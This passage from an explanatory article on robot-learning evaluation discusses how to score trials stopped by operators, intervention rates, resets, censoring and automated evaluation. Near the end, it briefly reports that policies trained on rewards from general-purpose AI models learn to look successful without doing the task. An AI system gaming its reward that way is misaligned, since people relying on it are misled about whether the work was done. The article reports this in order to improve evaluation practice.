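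Two recent methods come closer to settling how to count a stopped trial. *CheckVLA* (2026) saves the state of a trial when an automatic monitor raises an alarm, then compares what happens from that point with and without a repair. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) studies software agents, not robots. It randomly assigns interventions, such as a review before an agent cancels an order, and uses the results to compare selective intervention with never intervening. A robotics laboratory could randomise whether a stuck arm gets help, but not stops that protect someone's hand.

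Before choosing a strategy, researchers have to decide what counts as part of the robot. A drug trial can define its treatment as a new drug plus a background drug whose dose is adjusted as needed, so that those adjustments don't count as intercurrent events. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a program that makes a small correction when a policy's proposed actions keep conflicting with one another. In one simulated benchmark, it raised a policy's success rate from 80.2% to 84.6%. Those extra successes count as the robot's if the program is part of the finished product, and successes that depend on a technician's nudge count only if the technician is part of the product too.

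### Scoring rules and intervention rates in use

*DiMuRe* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) uses a strict version of the failure rule, in which a run that ends in a safety stop counts as unsuccessful even if the final state meets the goal. In one test, a policy called π0.5 attempted 40 simulated tasks while the researchers tried to move the container it was supposed to put an object in. The policy succeeded in 36 runs, with one safety stop, compared with 39 of 40 when nothing moved.

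With only one stopped run, the counting rule matters little. The success rate is 90% if that run counts as a failure, 92.3% if it is left out, and 92.5% if it counts as a success. A larger uncertainty comes from the 18 runs in which the container never moved, because the disturbance didn't apply or the robot never reached the point that would trigger it. Yi and colleagues keep these runs in the total so that a policy can't improve its score by failing early, but this means the 90% partly measures performance on undisturbed tasks. If all four failures came from the 22 disturbed runs, the success rate in those was 82%.

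A success rate also doesn't show how much help the robot received. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey published in June, define an intervention rate and report the success rate beside it:

intervention rate = average over all trials of (time steps under intervention / time steps in the trial)

If each of the ten stops in the mug example lasted six seconds of a 60-second trial, the intervention rate would be 2%. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses the same term for the share of trials with any intervention, which would be 20%. Kim and colleagues also point out that the rate is very sensitive to the threshold for intervening, so researchers should publish that threshold with the rate.

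The measured share of time an operator helps also depends on how trials are averaged. Suppose an operator helps for ten seconds in a 20-second trial and not at all in a 180-second one. The average of the two shares is 25%, but the operator helped for only 5% of the total time. *I3L* (2026), on robots that move around while handling objects, averages by trial when comparing tasks but pools the time when comparing operators. It also reports the number and length of takeovers, so readers can distinguish ten short takeovers from one long one.

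Researchers also have to decide whether the clock runs while someone is helping the robot. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), in which a robot practises without anyone routinely resetting the scene, pauses the clock and counts the human's time separately. One version of the system stopped to ask for help after repeated failures. It needed 57 seconds of robot time and 10.4 seconds of human attention per success, while the version without this limit needed 50 and 2.3 seconds. Robot time alone would have made the two versions look similar. The comparison covers only five sessions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

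### When each rule is defensible

Counting stops as failures is a good default for a robot that will work alone. It gives the lowest success rate consistent with the record, if the operator's presence didn't affect the trials that ran to the end. But comparing two policies this way is fair only if the operator uses the same threshold for taking over from both, which is more likely if the operator doesn't know which policy is running.

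Counting assisted successes makes sense when the robot will have the same kind of help in everyday use, as a warehouse robot with a remote operator would. The report then has to give the amount of help beside the result, which for the first policy would be "86% success, with help in 20% of trials". The FDA similarly suggests reporting how many patients used additional medication.

Leaving a trial out is defensible only when the stop had nothing to do with the robot, such as one caused by a fire alarm. Even then, repeating the trial from the same starting position is better. The FDA treats the scheduled end of a study as a missing-data problem, but not a patient's switch to another drug, and it allows different strategies for different events. A laboratory could therefore repeat trials interrupted by a fire alarm and count those stopped because of a swinging arm as failures.

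Censoring is the most honest choice when the question is whether the robot works on its own and nobody knows how the stopped trials would have ended. If the resulting range is too wide for a decision, engineers may be able to recreate the ten stopped trials safely, let the arm continue, and replace the range with a single estimate. If four of the ten succeeded, the total would be 39 successes in 50 trials, or 78%.

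### Separate columns for safety and task success

In *SafeStage* (2026), which tested four policies, 23.9% of all runs completed the task but violated a safety requirement. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) uses the term "safe noncompletion" for an unfinished task that ends in a stable state without harm. A stop doesn't guarantee safe noncompletion. In one test the paper describes, an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it.

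A safety score alone can be just as misleading, because a robot that never moves will not hit anything. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) therefore counts runs in which the robot never moves as task failures instead of dropping them.

The mug example could have the following safety record.

| | No safety violation | Safety violation | Unknown without the operator |
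|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without help | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| Failed | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Stopped | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The arm finished safely and without help in 62% of trials. The observed violation rate was 12%, but it could have been as high as 32% without the operator. Counting stops as failures gives a cautious estimate of task success, but counting only observed violations can make the arm look safer than it is, so the safety column needs its own bounds.

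Some tests count safety stops and task failures together. Kim and colleagues describe one that stops a trial and counts it as a failure if the contact force exceeds 30 newtons for three consecutive steps. This is a reasonable safety rule, but the success rate alone doesn't show whether failures came from pressing too hard or dropping the mug.

### Partial credit and repeated help

Robots often fail long tasks near the end, so researchers may give credit for each completed stage. Kim and colleagues describe a progress score equal to the number of completed subtasks divided by the total. Chen and colleagues score their long real-world task by stages but use plain success rates for most of their other tests.

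Suppose making coffee has five stages. The robot completes three, a person does the fourth, and the robot completes the fifth. The score is 100% if every completed stage counts, 80% if only the robot's own stages count, and 60% if counting ends at the first intervention. The 80% score is hard to interpret because the person may have left the cup in an ideal position for the last stage. The 60% score is the best measure of what the robot did alone, though it leaves out anything the robot could have done later.

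Average progress can also hide whether a robot ever finishes the task. A robot that completes four of the five stages in every trial scores 80% without ever making a coffee. A robot that makes the coffee in four trials out of five and does nothing in the other also scores 80%.

Counting any intervention as a failure becomes harsher as tasks get longer. A robot that needs help at random once every 30 minutes on average would complete 85% of five-minute tasks without help but only 14% of one-hour tasks, even though its interventions per hour would be the same for both. Errors by an automatic monitor also accumulate. If the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check and the checks are independent, 63% of trials with 100 checks will have at least one false alarm. *CheckVLA* therefore counts unnecessary first interventions by trial rather than by time step.

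*SafeManip* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure safety violations with more than one denominator. On one benchmark, the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% for single-step tasks to 60% for long ones. But the time spent in unsafe states, divided by the number of events that could lead to a violation, fell as tasks got longer, because longer tasks contain more such events.

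### Fixing the rule before the trials

A laboratory that chooses its rule after seeing the results could report anything from 70% to 87.5% for the first policy, and could declare either policy the winner. It could do this without being dishonest, because most of the rules are defensible. In its guidance, the FDA advises researchers to define what they want to estimate before a trial begins. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a test of how robots adapt to sudden changes, applies a similar principle. It fixes all decisions about the test cases before any policy is evaluated, and it keeps every assigned case in the score.

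Yi and colleagues' main results depend partly on a later choice about which cases to count. Besides testing π0.5, they added recovery methods to a set of robot programs and ran them through 891 disturbed cases. They left 90 cases in which the target moved by only six centimetres out of the headline figures, a choice they made during development and did not register in advance. In those 90 cases, the simpler recovery system succeeded 67 times, compared with 79 for the original programs. Excluding them raises that system's overall improvement from 15.7 to 19 percentage points. Yi and colleagues disclose the choice and publish both sets of figures.

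A written rule for the mug trials would fit on half a page. It would define what counts as an intervention, list the reasons for repeating a trial, and set the time limit and the amount of help allowed. It would also state when to judge success, because a mug can reach the shelf and then fall off. If the rule doesn't cover an event, someone who doesn't know which policy was running should score the trial, and the laboratory should publish the result under both scores.

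## How robot learning papers report interventions, resets and stops

A rule for scoring stopped trials helps readers only if the paper also gives the counts, and many papers don't even report how many trials they ran. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, checked 113 papers on robot hands that learn to handle objects and found only 70 that report the number of trials behind a success rate. The true number may be a little higher, since Abuelsamen may have missed counts that some papers gave. Of the 113 papers, 98 define success, but no two definitions are the same. One grasping paper requires the hand to hold the object for 20 seconds, another for half a second.

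*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action policies. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none gave a confidence interval. No one appears to have published a count of how many papers report interventions, stops or discarded trials. The comparison below therefore uses a small sample of papers, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, and can't show how common any practice is.

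### Where people step in

| When | What a person does | Effect on the reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Demonstrates the task | Changes the policy, but not how its trials are scored |
| During training | Takes over and corrects the robot | Changes the policy, but not how its later trials are scored |
| Between test trials | Puts the robot and objects back | Decides which starting situations the robot faces |
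| During a test trial | Frees a stuck arm or returns a dropped object | Can turn a failure into a success |
| During a test trial | Ends a run that looks dangerous | Hides the outcome, so the rate depends on the scoring rule |

Resets are easy to overlook because they happen between scored trials. In *Practice Is Not Free*, one policy moves a cube to a tray and another brings it back, so each task resets the other. When a person placed the cube by hand, the first policy succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials. In the loop without routine human resets, the same policy succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts, or 60%. At first it had failed five out of five attempts in the loop, because each attempt began wherever the arm had finished the last one. Returning the arm to a fixed pose between attempts removed that problem, which would not have appeared if a person had reset the robot before every trial.

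Resets can also favour one policy over another. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting positions, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so a laboratory that gave one policy the easy positions and the other the hard ones would have found a large difference. The first policy later succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the laboratory was reorganised and in none of eight afterwards, from the same four positions. The researchers could tell that something in the room had changed only because they had kept the positions fixed.

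### How a trial ends

The 2024 protocol for the Universal Manipulation Interface, by Chi and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest, but it lists every reason for ending a trial:

- the operator thought the robot was about to do something dangerous;
- the robot entered a fault state, for example after a collision or excessive force;
- time ran out, usually after three to five times the median duration of the task;
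- the operator judged that the robot had succeeded.

Chi and colleagues admit that these criteria are partly subjective and refer readers to a video of all the reported experiments. The protocol doesn't give the number of trials that ended for each reason, though viewers might be able to count them from the video.

The generous time limit lets a robot recover from its own mistakes. A trial still counted as a success if an object bounced off the side of a bin onto the table and the robot later tossed it in. *EgoRecovery* (2026) also allows retries within five minutes, but ends the run if the robot returns to its starting pose or starts the task over. This rule sensibly stops a policy from erasing a failed attempt, but it also penalises a household robot that clears up its mess and tries again, even though its owner might be quite happy with that.

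In *Recova* (2026), an operator judges 20 trials for each task and set-up. The system's session log records which controller was acting and how each episode ended. It also keeps failed stretches of movement, though the researchers leave them out of the training data. Someone who disagrees with the scoring could use a log like this to apply a different rule later.

Arkhangelskiy measures how long a robot arm takes to move each item from one bin to another. If a safety stop interrupts an attempt, that attempt counts as one that would never have succeeded. If time runs out or the operator ends the run, the unfinished attempt counts as censored in the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

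This works reasonably well for a fixed time limit, but operator stops are often informative censoring. Suppose an arm makes ten attempts and five succeed within 20 seconds. The operator then stops four in which the arm looks stuck, and the last one succeeds after 40 seconds. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of success within 40 seconds is 100%, because the only attempt still running succeeded. If the four stopped attempts would have failed anyway, the correct figure is 60%. Anyone using this method should report operator stops separately from timeouts.

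### UniIntervene's two rates

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report success and intervention rates side by side in *UniIntervene*. They trained a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and pressing a memory module into its slot. During training, a person could take over with a 3D mouse when the robot seemed unlikely to make progress. The UniIntervene program does much of this work instead. It checks whether the arm is making progress and, if not, steers it towards a situation from which earlier attempts went well.

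| Training method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 54% | Not applicable |
| Human corrections | 81% | 34.3% |
| Human corrections and failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| Human corrections and UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The two rates in the last row describe different phases. The 88% success rate comes from 20 trials of each task after training, while the 14.6% intervention rate is the share of time that humans intervened during three training runs. The intervention rate therefore measures how much human work the training took and doesn't show how much help the finished robot needs.

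The intervention rate also counts only human control, so a robot that relied heavily on UniIntervene's own corrections could still have a low rate. Those corrections matter less if UniIntervene will remain part of the finished robot, but a reader would still want to know how often it acted.

Deng and colleagues report an 8.6% improvement in success, which is the relative increase from 81% to 88%. The difference is seven percentage points, and with 100 trials per method it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for less human work is stronger, because the intervention rate fell by roughly half or more on every task, although that rate depends on when the operator chose to take over.

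Trials after training also can't show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the robot again. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots learn by trial and error from random movements. The simulated results come from three training runs per task, but the real-world results come from one. Testing that one trained robot a thousand times would give a precise success rate for that robot but wouldn't show how reliably the training method works.

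### Human time per success

*Practice Is Not Free* measures interventions while the robot is working. The last section gave the paper's figures for human time per success with and without a limit on retries, and the table adds the counts behind them.

| | No retry limit | Help after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions of about ten minutes | 3 | 2 |
| Valid attempts | 47 | 32 |
| Successes | 37 | 21 |
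| Interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Interventions per success | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

The apparent doubling of interventions under the retry limit could easily be chance, because there were only five interventions under one rule and six under the other, and five of the six came from a single session. The more than fourfold increase in human time depends heavily on one repair that took 130 seconds. Without it, human time under the retry limit would have been about 4.2 seconds per success. The researchers attribute only 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds to the retry limit itself. Most of the rest was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which can happen under either rule.

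The paper is a good model for reporting what went wrong during a study. The researchers excluded three earlier sessions because the clock had kept running while people helped. They also excluded two attempts that lasted less than two seconds, using a cut-off they chose after seeing them. Including those two attempts would raise the success rate under the retry limit from 66% to 68%. After the first two sessions, one under each rule, they had to refit a part of the arm's wrist. Because the paper reports all this, readers can check that none of it changes the conclusion that five sessions are too few to choose between the rules. The researchers had planned 20 per rule.

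### What automated evaluation solves and hides

Many of these difficulties arise because a person has to stand beside the robot. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of that person's work with software. After each trial, one program classifies the result as a success or failure from a camera image, and another resets the scene. If several resets fail, or a motor won't restart, the system messages someone on call.

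In one 24-hour run, a robot arm opened and closed a drawer in about 850 trials and needed a person three times. With so few interventions, the long-run rate could be from about one in 100 trials to one in 1,400. Zhou and colleagues estimate that automation saves more than 99% of the human time, assuming one minute of work per intervention. They also assume that the person on call takes half an hour to respond by day and eight hours at night, so the robot would stand idle for about five hours.

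AutoEval removes the bias that arises when human evaluators get bored, hope that one policy will win, or apply different limits to different policies. It can also run enough trials to reveal slow changes. In a series of 450 trials with one policy, the success rate began to fall after about eight hours because the motors had overheated, so the system now rests them for 20 minutes every six hours.

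AutoEval's results also agree well with trials run by people, with an average correlation of 0.94 across six policies and five tasks. The largest disagreement was on folding a cloth, where AutoEval measured a 24% success rate for one policy and people measured 6%. One gap that large among 30 comparisons may be due to chance.

Automation doesn't remove the protections. AutoEval keeps the arm inside a fixed workspace and limits how hard each joint can push. The researchers also taped the drawer and the cloth to the table, and covered one sink with plastic wrap so that the gripper wouldn't jam. These are sensible ways to keep a cheap robot working all night, but they also hide failures. A policy that would have swept the arm into a shelf stops at the boundary, and one that pulls too hard can't drag the drawer off the table. If the human-run trials used the same limits, their agreement with AutoEval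 can't show which failures the limits hid.

Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials closely and found that many involved a motor failure caused by harsh contact with the scene. AutoEval repeats such trials and leaves the failed ones out of the success rate. This favors rough policies, which cause more motor failures than gentle ones. Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 scored trials, and another 20 trials end in motor failures. The reported rate is 80%, but counting the motor failures against the policy would give 57%. AutoEval also shows its users how often motors restarted and people intervened, but readers of a paper won't see this if it reports only the success rate.

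The program that judges success can be wrong too: in the same 50 trials, it recorded three failures as successes. The errors could be worse if a laboratory used the same program to train a policy and then to test it. Schroeder and colleagues report that when general-purpose AI models provide the reward, policies quickly learn to look successful without doing the task. Training and testing should therefore use separate judging programs.

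Logging how close the robot came to each hidden limit is a partial remedy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest writing requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time. One of their rules requires a robot arm's hand to stay above a certain height whenever the arm touches a bowl. A program checks the rule against the recorded data and calculates a margin, which is negative if the robot broke the rule. The same method could show that one policy stayed close to AutoEval's force limit all night while another stayed well below it.

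### Five papers side by side

A dash in the table leaves the point open.

| Paper | Interventions | What ends a trial or brings help | Who decides | Resets | Excluded trials | Hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | No count in the protocol | Danger, fault, timeout or success | Operator, or automatic for faults and timeouts | By hand, matched with a camera | Not covered in the protocol | End the trial |
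| Zhou and colleagues | 3 in 24 hours | Step limit; help if resets or motor restarts fail | Software | Automatic | Trials with motor failures, then repeated | Listed in the user's report |
| Arkhangelskiy | — | Safety stop, timeout or operator stop | Operator, for some stops | Starting positions not matched between policies | Keeps runs with no successes | — |
| Deng and colleagues | 14.6% of training steps with UniIntervene | Takeover in training when progress looks unlikely | Operator and software | Random starting positions | — | — |
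| *Practice Is Not Free* | 5 and 6 | 48-second limit; help if the cube is out of reach or, under one rule, after two failures | Software | The two tasks reset each other, with human help if needed | 3 sessions and 2 attempts | Wrist refitted after two sessions |

Even when two papers both count interventions, the counts may not be comparable. AutoEval needed help in about 0.4% of trials, while without the retry limit, the arm in *Practice Is Not Free* needed it about once every nine attempts. The second rate is about thirty times higher, but it includes placing the cube at the start of a session. A loose cube can also roll out of reach, unlike a drawer taped to the table.

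### What a paper should report

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed definition of success before the trials. They watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over as it put it down. Two of the three people watching called this a failure and the third a success. They advise having the person who designed the behaviour write the definition and someone else judge the trials. They also recommend rotating the policies within one session, from matched starting positions, and keeping the judge from knowing which one is running. Two years later, Arkhangelskiy also considers blind rotation within a session the most useful single step.

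They also recommend answering a list of yes-or-no questions for each trial, including whether the robot collided with anything. In a pancake-flipping test, one policy succeeded in 11 of 17 trials and had collisions in two, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

These recommendations make comparisons between policies much fairer, but a paper could follow them without reporting how many trials the operator stopped. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) comes closer to requiring that count by recommending that researchers be explicit about human assistance. It gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the probability of a failure that never occurred in 20 independent trials, and the same bound applies to operator stops.

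Together with the gaps in the papers above, this guidance suggests a short list of things to report:

1. The number of trials started, scored, repeated and left out, with the reason for each one not scored.
2. Every way a trial could end, who or what decided, and how many trials ended that way.
3. The number and total length of human interventions during testing, separate from those during training.
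4. Who reset the scene, and how closely they matched the starting positions.
5. Any limits on speed, force and workspace, and how often the robot reached them.
6. Hardware faults and repairs, and when they happened.
7. Whether the people who stopped and judged the trials knew which policy was running.

The laboratory testing the mug-shelving arm in the last section could report most of this in a few sentences. It might write that it started 52 trials and repeated two after a camera cable came loose. An operator who didn't know which policy was running stopped ten of the remaining 50, seven because the arm was moving towards the edge of the table and three because it was stuck. The operator helped in all ten, for 60 seconds in total, and the arm finished eight. The arm reached its force limit in 14 trials, including nine that counted as successes. With a video and a log of each trial, other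 researchers could rescore the results under whichever rule suits their question.
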